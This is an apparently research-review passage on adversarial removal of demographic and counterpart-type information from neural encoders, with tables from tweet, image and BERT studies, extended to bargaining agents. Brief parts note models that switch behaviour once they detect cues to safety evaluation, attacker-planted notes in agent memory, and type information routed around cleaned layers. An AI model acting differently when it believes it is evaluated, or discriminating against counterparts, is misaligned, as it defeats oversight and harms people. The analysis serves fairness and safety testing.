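| Standard adversary | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Best larger adversary | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Best other value of λ | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

No setting worked best for everything. An adversary with 8,000 units worked best for gender, while for age 500 units worked best and 5,000 left more leakage than no adversary. Using five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but using two gave 57.4%, which was worse than using one. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a score on 10,000 tweets can easily vary by a point. Picking the best of many settings also exaggerates the improvement.

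Stronger pressure also made the main task harder to learn. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never did better than chance. With five adversaries, it stayed at chance for five epochs before it began to learn, and with ten it never learned. Results did not improve when the adversary was restarted periodically, given more layers or trained for a while before it influenced the encoder, or when the methods were combined. In the 80/20 version, the probe recovered more about race after training with larger adversaries than with the standard one, and using five adversaries reduced leakage only from 10.6 points to 8.6.

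*BLIND* (2022), which proposes a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, reports the same instability. It calls an early attempt at adversarial training, meant as a baseline, "highly unstable and impractical". Conditions for adversarial training would be less stable in a bargaining agent that learns from noisy rewards than in these classifiers.

### Gender, or one sample of people?

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the attribute in general. The corpus for gender and age had only 436 authors, so each contributed hundreds of tweets. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues asked whether the probes had learned anything that would hold for other people and other kinds of text.

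They distinguish three kinds of correlation between text and attribute:

- A *prevalent* correlation holds in most contexts. Phrases such as "as a mother" indicate gender almost anywhere.
- A *sample-specific* correlation holds within one kind of text. "Bling" may suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films.
- An *accidental* correlation is a coincidence in a finite set of data.

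The length of GPT-4's answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment looks like a sample-specific cue to counterpart type, since length was a much weaker cue for GPT-5. A particular model's stock phrase would also be sample-specific, and "books" would be an accidental sign of an AI if the AI games in a training set involved more talk of books.

Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments with the original code and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who were not in the training data. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to texts from other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing scores 50% throughout.

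| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same corpus | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| 100 other Twitter authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

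After adversarial training, the probes still beat chance on new authors from the same corpus. They did no better than chance on most other texts, and neither did probes of the encoder trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original results reflected features of one sample and had not properly established that even the untreated encoder was biased. They add that this does not show whether adversarial training works well.

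However, some probes scored higher with adversarial training than without it. The age probe's score on blogs rose from close to chance to 55.1%, and the gender probe's score on the 100 other Twitter authors also rose. Barrett and colleagues read this as a sign that the adversary had mainly kept the network from overfitting its training sample.

The paper's marks of statistical significance are hard to follow. It marks 50.7% on 6,400 tweets as significantly different from chance, but not 52.6% on 49,600 tweets. If every tweet were an independent trial, the second result would be significant and the first would not. Tweets by one person resemble each other, which is a good reason for caution about a sample of 100 authors, but it doesn't explain why 50.7% is marked as significant.

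As a further check, Barrett and colleagues asked 28 people to guess the author's gender for tweets that ten probes had all classified correctly and confidently. The participants' average ratings for men's and women's tweets did not differ significantly, but this is little evidence about what a network can extract.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a classifier could recover the attribute from the vectors after training on labelled examples of the same kind. Barrett and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one collection would still work on another. A probe can fail that second test even when the attribute is fully recoverable, if the new texts encode it differently. For example, a number in the vector might be high for women in tweets and low for women in reviews. A probe trained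 on tweets would then get reviews wrong, but one trained on reviews would get them right. Barrett and colleagues trained no probes on the other collections, so their results do not show whether the information was absent or only encoded differently.

Which test matters for a bargaining agent depends on whether its policy keeps learning after release. A policy that stops learning before release can discriminate only with the cues it learned in training. If those cues fail on new counterparts, it can no longer sort them reliably by type, though it may still treat them arbitrarily, for instance by demanding 7 from anyone who writes at length. A policy that keeps learning can find new cues, so a failed transfer test does not rule out discrimination.

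The replication did not test race, which had leaked most strongly in the original study. That leak had persisted on 166,000 new tweets, although these came from the same corpus and their labels partly reflected vocabulary. The dispute therefore weakens the evidence for lasting leakage of gender and age, but not of race. Race is arguably the better analogy for counterpart type, since both show clearly in wording. But cues to an AI's identity change between model generations, so the warning about sample-specific correlations also applies to counterpart type.

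### The hidden layer and the output

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, tried to improve training with several adversaries by penalizing overlap between the features they learn. Adversaries that differ only in their random starts tend to learn the same features, so extra ones add little. If *H*ᵢ and *H*ⱼ are the matrices of hidden-layer values that two adversaries compute for the same batch of tweets, the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of *H*ᵢᵀ*H*ⱼ, summed over all pairs of adversaries. A pair adds nothing to the penalty when every feature of one adversary is orthogonal to every feature of the other, so minimizing the penalty pushes the adversaries to predict race from different features.

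They used the same corpus of dialect tweets, with an 80/20 link between race and sentiment in training and none in testing. Their encoder began with DeepMoji, a network other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. They left DeepMoji fixed and trained only two layers on top. They measured how well a linear probe recovered race from the last hidden layer and from the classifier's output scores. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two dialect groups on tweets of each sentiment.

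| Method | Task accuracy | Race from hidden layer | Race from output | Gap on the two sentiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71.6 | 85.6 | 70.1 | 31.8 / 48.4 |
| Null-space projection | 68.5 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 25.1 / 40.7 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 84.3 | 61.5 | 13.0 / 28.6 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 12.0 / 31.8 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 84.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 / 24.7 |

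The diverse adversaries barely reduced leakage from the hidden layer, which fell from 85.6% to 84.5%. But they greatly reduced leakage from the output, and the classifier treated the two groups more equally. Null-space projection left far less information about the group in the hidden layer, at least as measured by a linear probe, but its classifier had larger gaps between the groups.

The classifier trained alongside the adversaries therefore used race less, although race remained easy to read one step earlier. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) makes the same distinction for image classifiers, where a feature may be readable but disconnected from the classifier's final layer. Such a disconnection could help an agent whose policy never changes, but a new policy on the same encoder might still use the feature. The linear probe was 84.5% accurate, so a policy that copied it could take a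 given action 69 percentage points more often for one group than for the other.

Han and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the fixed encoder, DeepMoji, and conclude that adversarial training must include the whole pretrained network. A linear probe could recover race from DeepMoji's representations alone 92% of the time. They had also chosen λ for the best task performance, not the least leakage. Engineers who attached a small protective layer to a fixed language model would face the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because such models have learned from far more varied text.

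Image classifiers show a similar drop at the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained networks to recognise objects and activities, then tried to infer the gender of the people pictured from the networks' outputs. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of this inference from 70.5% to 64.9% for objects and from 76.9% to 62.7% for activities, with little loss of task performance. Blacking out faces barely helped with either. Balancing the data also did little for activities, and gender could still be inferred 74.8% of the time when every activity had equal numbers of men and women. The researchers suspect that unlabelled features are responsible. If children appear more often in pictures of women, for example, a network that associates children with cooking will associate women with cooking too. They treat all their probe scores as lower bounds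 on the true leakage.

### Adversarial Scrubbing

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained a larger encoder, the language model BERT, together with a two-layer network called the scrubber. BERT passes its vector to the scrubber, and both the task classifier and the adversary take the scrubber's output as input. Training alternates between improving the adversary and updating everything else to lower the task loss and raise the entropy of the adversary's output. Roy and Boddeti had used the same entropy objective on images.

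They also tried penalising the probability that the adversary gave to the true class. This failed for attributes with two values. The scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the opposite class, so a fresh probe could still read the attribute. This is the sign flip from the worked example, but in a large network. Counterpart type also has two values, so an engineer should expect the same problem with this penalty.

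Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues offer a proof that the encoder and scrubber converge without leaking the attribute. The proof assumes that training converges, that the adversary is optimal, and that its loss is a convex function of its weights. Convexity holds for a one-layer adversary like theirs, but even an optimal one-layer adversary can miss patterns that a deeper probe finds.

The proof also has a more serious gap, because it assumes that the encoder maximizes the adversary's loss. The encoder is also trained on its task, which may reward keeping the attribute. In the ten-unit game with λ = 1, the encoder that fully reveals type has the best combined score even against a perfect adversary. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee removal when an agent earns more by using its counterpart's type. An earlier step in the proof also assumes that raising the entropy of the adversary's output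 always raises its loss, which is false when the adversary is confidently wrong.

The experiments are more informative than the proof. Besides accuracy, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured description length, which reflects how much data a probe needs. It can be explained with a sender who knows everyone's race and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data, and both sides train the same probe on them. They use its predictions to compress the next block of labels, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. If the vectors reveal race clearly, the probe predicts well from early on and the whole message is short. If two probes reach the same final accuracy, the one that needed more examples produces a longer message. A longer message after removal therefore means that the attribute has become harder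 to extract.

The table compares BERT trained only for the task against the scrubber's output. In each cell, the first number is before removal and the second is after.

| Attribute and task | F1 score (guessing = 50) | Description length | Accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 81.7 / 58.2 | 176.2 / 290.6 | 31.2 / 8.2 |
| Gender, mention | 68.6 / 48.6 | 267.6 / 313.9 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
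| Age, mention | 59.0 / 50.5 | 295.4 / 315.1 | 10.1 / 4.7 |

The method removed a larger share of the race information than the earlier experiments had, but BERT held more of it to begin with. The remaining 8.2 points exceed the 4.8 points that five adversaries had left in the much weaker LSTM. For age, the probe's accuracy was 54.7% on balanced data, although its F1 score of 50.5 on the same data looks like guesswork. F1 can mislead because it falls when a probe favours one answer, even if its answers are informative. Of the three attributes, only gender came close to chance on both measures.

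The protection also applied only to the scrubber's output. Probing BERT's own vector, one step earlier in the same trained system, gave F1 scores of 69.7 for race and above 62 for both gender and age. An agent whose policy can access earlier vectors, as language models do when they write more than one word, would bypass the scrubber.

In a version with labels for both gender and age, training against an adversary for age did not remove gender, which could still be predicted with an F1 score of 62.6, down from 69.3. With one adversary for each attribute, both scores fell to about 54. By analogy, an engineer who wants to hide both whether a counterpart is human or AI and which model it is should probably train against an adversary for each.

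### Re-evaluations in 2026

The experiments up to 2021 used small encoders and mostly one kind of probe, but more recent work has tried stronger probes on the same data. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) ran several nonlinear probes on each method's representations and counted only the most accurate. They compared five earlier methods, including Adversarial Scrubbing. With the best of the five on BERT encoders trained for the task, probe accuracy for race was still 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 points above chance in the sentiment task. For gender in a set of short biographies, it was 14 points above chance.

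Adversarial Scrubbing therefore left at least 13 points of leakage in the sentiment task, compared with 8.2 in the original experiments. The comparison does not show whether better probes or differences in training explain the gap. Either way, the original figure understated how much information someone could recover from the vectors with enough effort.

Akbari and colleagues propose Obliviator, a method that needs no trained adversary. It minimises a statistical measure of dependence that, for suitable functions, is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. In their tests, the probes' accuracy in predicting the attribute fell close to chance, often with a modest drop in task performance. But they kept removing information until their chosen probes were near chance, so the result is strongest for probes of those kinds. The drop in task performance was larger when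 the attribute correlated with the task label in the training sample, as counterpart type would if AIs concede more often than people.

Two further studies found similar results. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) trained age-predicting networks with an adversary whose predictions became steadily worse, then recovered much of the hidden information with plain logistic regression. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tried, after training, to remove the patient's race from language-model vectors that summarise medical records. With five equally common groups, guessing scores 20%. The most successful linear method brought a linear probe down to 20.5%, but a nonlinear probe still reached 21.2%. The leak is small and the method was not adversarial, but testing with only the linear probe would have made the leak look even smaller.

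*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing nonlinear methods leave open whether the attribute is gone or "merely harder to recover". It offers a new method that is guaranteed to remove the attribute completely, but the guarantee depends on conditions on the whole population that a finite sample cannot fully confirm.

A strong signal can remain even when the overall probe score is good. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested removal on personal records and chest X-rays, using five kinds of probe. They measured readability by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Their main method, which maps each group's data onto a common distribution and uses no adversary, reduced the best probe's score to 0.52–0.58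 on the personal records and 0.62–0.64 on the X-rays. None of the methods they tried achieved exact invariance.

They then ran the probes separately within each label group. On Dutch census records, training for full invariance had lowered the overall probe score from 0.77 to 0.52, which suggested nearly perfect removal. Among people with the same task label, however, the probe scored 0.79, slightly more than the 0.77 it had reached before removal. The two groups the probe was trained to tell apart had very different rates of the outcome, so the encoder could match their overall distributions only by encoding people with the same outcome differently depending on their group. Training for conditional invariance lowered the score within label groups to 0.56 and left the overall score at 0.68. It also preserved almost all of the task accuracy, which full invariance had reduced sharply.

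Parikh and colleagues conclude that being able to read group membership from a representation does not by itself explain unfair treatment, since relevant facts can themselves reveal group membership. Their Dutch result also implies that a bargaining agent's encoder could pass an overall probe for counterpart type and still reveal type to a policy that had learned, from the counterpart's later offers, how little the counterpart would accept.

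## What leakage means for an agent that acts over many rounds

The fresh probes in the text experiments made each prediction from one short text. A bargaining agent may face the same counterpart, whose type stays the same, for a hundred rounds. Suppose the agent guesses type with 56% accuracy, the figure a fresh probe reached for race in the first tweet experiment, and demands 7 units from apparent AIs and 5 from apparent humans. On average it demands 0.24 units more per round from AIs than from humans. Over 100 rounds the difference comes to 24 units, even if the guesses never improve.

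An agent's guesses about its counterpart's type may well improve over many rounds, because the agent can combine what it learned from earlier messages with the latest one. It can also ask questions, which a tweet classifier cannot do.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose each message points to the right type with probability 0.56, errors are independent across messages, and the agent goes with the majority. After an odd number of messages *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × 0.56^*k* × 0.44^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages out of *n*.

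| Messages | Accuracy of the majority vote | Average extra demand on AIs (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 25 | 73% | 0.9 |
| 101 | 89% | 1.6 |
| 201 | 96% | 1.8 |

Accuracy rises because the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to *n*, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of *n*. After 25 messages, the expected lead is 3 votes and the typical scatter is 5. After 201 messages, the lead is 24 and the scatter is 14. Over 100 rounds, an agent that updates its majority vote before every demand would ask an AI for about 110 units more than it would ask a human for, instead of 24 units more.

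In an earlier example, telling the types apart raised the agent's earnings only if its signal was right more than 83% of the time. A majority vote over about 65 messages exceeds that accuracy, so an agent that at first had no reason to act on the leak could later have one.

Santos-Grueiro makes the same point about cues to safety evaluation and warns that weak cues may be enough for a model to switch behavior reliably once it aggregates them over time. His limit on differences in treatment allows a gap of up to 12 percentage points after a single message with 56% accuracy, and up to 60 points after 25 independent messages, which together carry up to 0.18 nats.

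This makes single-message tests hard to rely on. To hold the majority vote to 56% accuracy after 101 messages, the engineers would have to reduce accuracy on each message to about 50.75%. A balanced test on 10,000 messages cannot reliably distinguish that from guessing.

Clues about a counterpart's type accumulate over rounds only if some part of the agent combines them. If the encoder compresses the whole history into one vector each round and the policy reads only that vector, then only that vector's leakage matters. A policy that can consult 25 stored vectors, or a running tally in its notes, can infer the type much more accurately than any single vector would allow.

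### When clues do not add up

Independence between messages is a strong assumption, because people and models have habits. A person who writes like a chatbot in the first message will probably do so in the tenth. Suppose that for 70% of counterparts each message indicates the correct type 65% of the time, and for the other 30% only 35% of the time. A guess from a single message is still right 56% of the time, but the majority vote reaches just 68% accuracy after 25 messages and never exceeds 70%. In the extreme case, where all of a counterpart's messages indicate the same type, accuracy stays at 56% however long the negotiation lasts.

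Some errors cluster by counterpart. On Hager and colleagues' chat transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the human 95.8% of the time when the AI had no special instructions, but only 59.0% of the time when a prompt gave the AI the persona of an introverted student. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6%. A persona prompt shapes the whole conversation, so a judge that reads more messages from the same AI would tend to repeat its mistake. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was about as accurate with the persona as without it, so the clustering depends on the judge.

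A leak specific to one sample doesn't help identify the type of a new counterpart. If the 56% accuracy comes from quirks of the people and models in the training games, accuracy on a stranger is 50%, and a majority vote over 201 guesses is also right only 50% of the time. Barrett and colleagues found that leaks of gender and age in tweets can fail to transfer in this way. For new authors from the same corpus, though, the gender probe kept 53.7% accuracy after adversarial training. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would raise that to 77%. Barrett and colleagues scored tweets one at a time, so their results don't show how much accuracy would actually grow.

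Leakage can also build up faster than the majority vote suggests. Suppose 12% of messages contain a phrase that identifies the type with certainty, and the rest carry no information about it. Single-message accuracy is again 56%. But an agent that waits for a telltale phrase, and guesses if none appears, has an 86% chance of naming the right type after 10 messages and 98% after 25. The rare words that caused part of the leak in the tweet experiments are weaker cues of this kind. Such cues can also point to only one type. After adversarial removal of gender, Barrett and colleagues' ten probes all classified the same 37 tweets confidently and correctly, and men had written all 37.

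Experiments on conversation length give mixed results. In Mitropolsky and colleagues' imitation games, the strong judges improved a great deal between the first turn and the third, but they chose their own questions and were telling one model from another. Hager and colleagues' judges only read transcripts, and their accuracy did not rise steadily with length. Across length groups, accuracy ranged from 79% to 100% for GPTZero, 59% to 86% for Opus 4.6 and 72% to 88% for GPT-5.5. Some of that variation may come from differences in the AIs and personas at each length, and the longest groups were small. The chats also lasted only five minutes, far short of a hundred rounds.

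Longer discussions don't seem to help people much either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to distinguish human group discussions from ones written by language models, and mistook the models' version for the human one in 39% of cases. Length had no significant effect on their success (*p* = 0.36). This is only weak evidence about whether length helps a network, because a network can extract cues that people overlook.

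The table of majority votes is therefore best read as an illustration of how a small leak could grow. These experiments did not measure how type information accumulates in an agent's representations over a long negotiation.

### Routes around a cleaned layer

Even if the cleaned vector reveals nothing, type can reach the agent's decisions by other paths.

The first is the one described earlier for language models, where later tokens draw on lower layers that an adversary at the last block does not read. If the agent's reply begins with the number 7, the demand is in the first token and depends on the cleaned vector. But if the reply begins "Thank you for your offer, I would suggest", the demand comes several tokens later and depends on vectors the adversary never read.

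The architecture makes this path available, but whether a trained agent would use it is an open question. Adversarial training changes weights that operate at every position, so cleaning one position may partly clean the others. Santos-Grueiro trained language models to stop changing their behaviour in response to cues such as the user's persona, and in some runs the unwanted behaviour disappeared from whole answers. This fits that possibility, but it would also happen if the first token determined the rest. There is better evidence that the information survives in earlier layers, since race could still be read from BERT's own vector in the Adversarial Scrubbing experiments.

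Notes and written reasoning are a second way for type information to leak. Many agents write a summary after each round and read it before the next. If an agent writes "this one is probably a bot", it turns a weak guess into a plain statement that it later reads. A note such as "hold firm with this one" has the same effect without mentioning the type, and a filter that looks for claims about identity would let it through.

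Wang and colleagues measured how strongly stored text can affect an agent by planting doubts about whether its counterparts were human. In the equal-penalty matrix, a false statement written once into the agent's profile moved the average choice to column 6.38, slightly below even treatment at column 7. A short false sentence added to every stored note moved the average to 3.05. The profile statement's effect faded over the experiment, but the effect of the notes persisted. Because an attacker wrote those sentences, the result shows that agents act on such notes, but not how often they would write them unprompted. Engineers can read notes and swap them between agents, which is much harder to do with vectors.

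The third path is new evidence, because an encoder that hides the style of the models it trained on may not hide the style of later models. Hager and colleagues' transcripts include Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s that rearranges the user's own words. GPTZero, whose training data came from modern language models, identified the human in only 59% of pairs with Eliza, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. An adversary that learned the statistical habits of current models could likewise miss an AI that is obvious from what it says, and training would then not have pushed the encoder to hide that evidence.

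Adversarial training does not discourage a negotiating agent from acting in ways that draw out new evidence of whether its counterpart is a person or a model. For example, a person may complain about a sudden steep demand, while a model may politely recalculate. If steep demands earn more on average, partly because the replies are informative, reinforcement learning will favour them even if the agent does not intend them as a test. None of the experiments described here tested for this effect.

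### Whether a readable type matters

Arguably, engineers should worry less about what a probe can read, since the game-playing models and tweet classifiers described earlier made little use, or less use, of information that probes could still recover. In an example from Santos-Grueiro that is closer to an agent, a Llama model given a moderate strength of adversarial training stopped agreeing with a false claim when the user was presented as a flat-Earther, although a probe could still detect the user's persona. Leakage does no harm if the agent's policy is fixed and ignores the counterpart's type.

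The opposite happened when Santos-Grueiro increased the adversarial strength for a Qwen model. The probe fell to chance about halfway through the increase, but the model kept agreeing with the flat-Earther until nearly the end. Either the model used a pattern the probe could not detect, or the persona influenced the answer by another path. Each behavioural reading came from a fixed test prompt, so the two examples don't show how common such mismatches are, but they do show that a probe's score can err in both directions.

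How much leakage matters depends on what happens to the agent after the test. If its policy will never change, measuring its demands directly is more informative than probing. But a policy that keeps learning from its earnings can exploit readable information as soon as doing so raises those earnings, which becomes more likely over many rounds. The same risk arises when someone else will build on the encoder. In both cases, leakage is a reasonable warning even if the agent's current demands are equal across counterpart types.

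### Whether hiding type could hurt people

Removal might also take away a protection for humans. Wang and colleagues' agents favoured their own group until the prompt described the other group as human. If an agent can no longer recognise humans but still sees another sign of group membership, such as a company name, it might treat a person in the other group as it would any outsider.

In the equal-penalty matrix, the student in the other group receives 5 points plus the number of the chosen column. With the average choices in that experiment, the student gets about 11.7 points when the agent believes the other group is human and 9.2 when everyone is an agent. If erasing type had the same effect as never mentioning humans, each person would lose about 2.5 points per decision.

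Perfect full invariance would prevent part of this. If the company name separated people from AIs in the training data, the encoder would have to remove the name too. The remaining risk is a marker that was unrelated to type in training but becomes related to it in use. For example, engineers might train the agent with mixed teams on both sides. A firm could then deploy it alongside other AI agents to negotiate with customers, nearly all of whom are people. Being outside the agent's team would then usually indicate a human, but the encoder would not have been trained to remove information about team membership.

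An agent that used to spare humans could also satisfy full invariance by exploiting everyone.

The objection rests on one small model, and Wang and colleagues did not remove any information from its representations. Favouritism returned when they planted doubts, which is some reason to expect similar behaviour from an agent that cannot recognise humans. But a network retrained to hide counterpart type might have learned a different default.

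Engineers can instead train equal treatment directly. They could run the agent on pairs of conversations that differ only in the counterpart's type or group, and penalise any difference between its two demands. The agent could still recognise humans, but it would learn to make the same demands of them as of other counterparts. The protection that Wang and colleagues describe appears to work only while the agent believes its counterpart is human, and an attacker could tamper with that belief. A rule of equal treatment has the advantage of applying whatever the agent believes about its counterpart.

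Direct training covers only the differences someone thought to include, and it gives no guarantee about the next policy. None of the studies covered here tests it on bargaining agents. Still, for an engineer who controls the agent throughout its use, it addresses the harm more directly than removal does, without putting the protection of humans at risk.

Wang and colleagues propose storing the counterpart's identity in protected fields, checking those fields at the start of each episode, and restoring them if they have changed. This makes recognition of humans more reliable, so it cannot work in an agent whose every decision passes through an encoder that hides the counterpart's type.

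### Legitimate uses of type

An agent can have good reasons to know whether it is dealing with a human or an AI. Hager and colleagues argue that autonomous agents need to tell the two apart to work well among both, to help protect human spaces and to defend themselves against hostile AI agents. An agent may also need to know so that it can tell people they are talking to a machine. Hager and colleagues cite the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act to support people's interest in knowing whether the other party is human.

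Knowing about its counterpart can also make an agent more helpful. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, explanations worked better for some weaker models when the explainer knew which model it was addressing. The experiment involved distinctions only among AIs, but the needs of a person and an AI probably differ at least as much as those of two AIs. A person may want a two-line summary and a day to think, while an AI may do better with a complete table of terms.

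Some of these uses don't require the agent to identify anyone as a person or an AI. It can tell every counterpart that it is an AI, offer both the summary and the table, and give everyone a day to reply. Fraud detection is harder to handle this way, since its purpose is to find the AI that claims to be a person.

One design would give verified information about the counterpart's type to a separate component that handles disclosure, format and security checks, while the policy that sets demands would read only the cleaned representation. This separation is fairly simple in a small purpose-built negotiator, but a single language model that writes the message and sets the price in the same sentence is exposed to the leakage routes described above. Even with separate components, type information could get back to the policy through the conversation. If the first component sends people a summary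 and AIs a table, the counterpart's reply will show which one it received.

### A direct test

An experiment on bargaining agents with real human and AI counterparts could settle most of these questions. It would compare at least three versions of the same agent: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial removal and one trained directly to treat humans and AIs equally. All three should play for the same rewards.

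The counterparts would be people and models from several families, each assigned a minimum share so that the engineers know what each would accept. The people in the test should all be new, and so should some of the model families, preferably including one released after training ended. The dispute over the tweet experiments shows that holding out individual messages isn't enough. Choi and colleagues' results also suggest that unfamiliar models would be a different test, because their judges were much worse at identifying models released after the judges' training data ended.

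The games should be run blind. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workable arrangement in which 17 people and 19 language models met in chat rooms of four. Every participant got an invented name and the same inputs, and the program that managed the rooms had no information about who was human. A bargaining experiment could do the same and keep the true types sealed until the analysis.

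After training, the engineers would freeze each encoder and train several fresh probes:

- a linear probe and a deeper one on the vector behind each demand, for single messages;
- a probe that reads everything the policy can reach, including earlier layers and notes, after 1, 5, 25 and 100 rounds;
- the same probes within groups of counterparts that have the same minimum share.

They should also run a statistical detector and a language-model judge on the raw messages, because Hager and colleagues found that each can miss what the other detects. If neither can identify type from the messages, a probe that performs at chance is little evidence that the removal method works.

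When the test uses whole histories, each counterpart counts as one case, however many messages they send. Detecting 56% accuracy at a 5% significance level with 80% power takes about 540 counterparts, half of them people, and 5,400 messages from 54 counterparts would not be a substitute. Recruiting enough people is feasible, since the three-player bargaining study on "human" and "AI" labels recruited more than 2,000.

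The engineers need to measure the agent's behaviour separately. The simplest comparison changes only a stated label, as Choi and colleagues did when they revealed or withheld a partner's name. A second comparison rewrites a counterpart's messages in a human or machine style but keeps every offer the same. Rewriting covers only known differences in style, so the engineers also need live games that compare people and AIs with the same minimum share. They should record agreements and final payoffs as well as demands, because an agent could ask both types for 5 units but walk away sooner from one.

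Two small additions would test the routes around the cleaned layer. The agent would have to state its demand as the first token of its reply in half the games, and only after a sentence of explanation in the other half. If unequal demands appear only when the explanation comes first, information about the counterpart's type probably passes through the later tokens. The engineers could also swap the agent's notes between matched games, so that an agent facing a person gets the notes from a game against an AI. If its demands change to match the notes, the notes carry that information.

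The results would support different conclusions:

| Fresh probes on new counterparts | Matched demands and agreements | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|
| At chance, for messages and histories | Equal | Removal works against probes of this strength |
| At chance for messages, above chance for histories | Equal | Clues accumulate, but this policy does not yet act on them |
| Above chance for both | Equal | Type is readable and unused, so the agent needs a new test after any change to its policy |
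| At chance for both | Unequal | Type reaches the decision by a path or pattern that the probes missed |
| Above chance for either | Unequal | Removal failed |
| Above chance only for familiar people and models | Equal for new ones | The leak is specific to the training sample |

The agent with ordinary training is the baseline needed to interpret this table. If it already treats people and AIs alike, equal demands after removal don't show that the method prevents discrimination. If people do worse against the agent with removal than against the ordinary one, that would support the objection about lost protection, even if the demands are equal. If direct training produces equal demands for new counterparts with a smaller loss of earnings, an engineer with a fixed policy would have little reason to hide type. To test whether removal offers something more, the experimenters would then freeze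 the encoder, let each policy keep learning from its earnings for a few thousand games, and measure the demands again.
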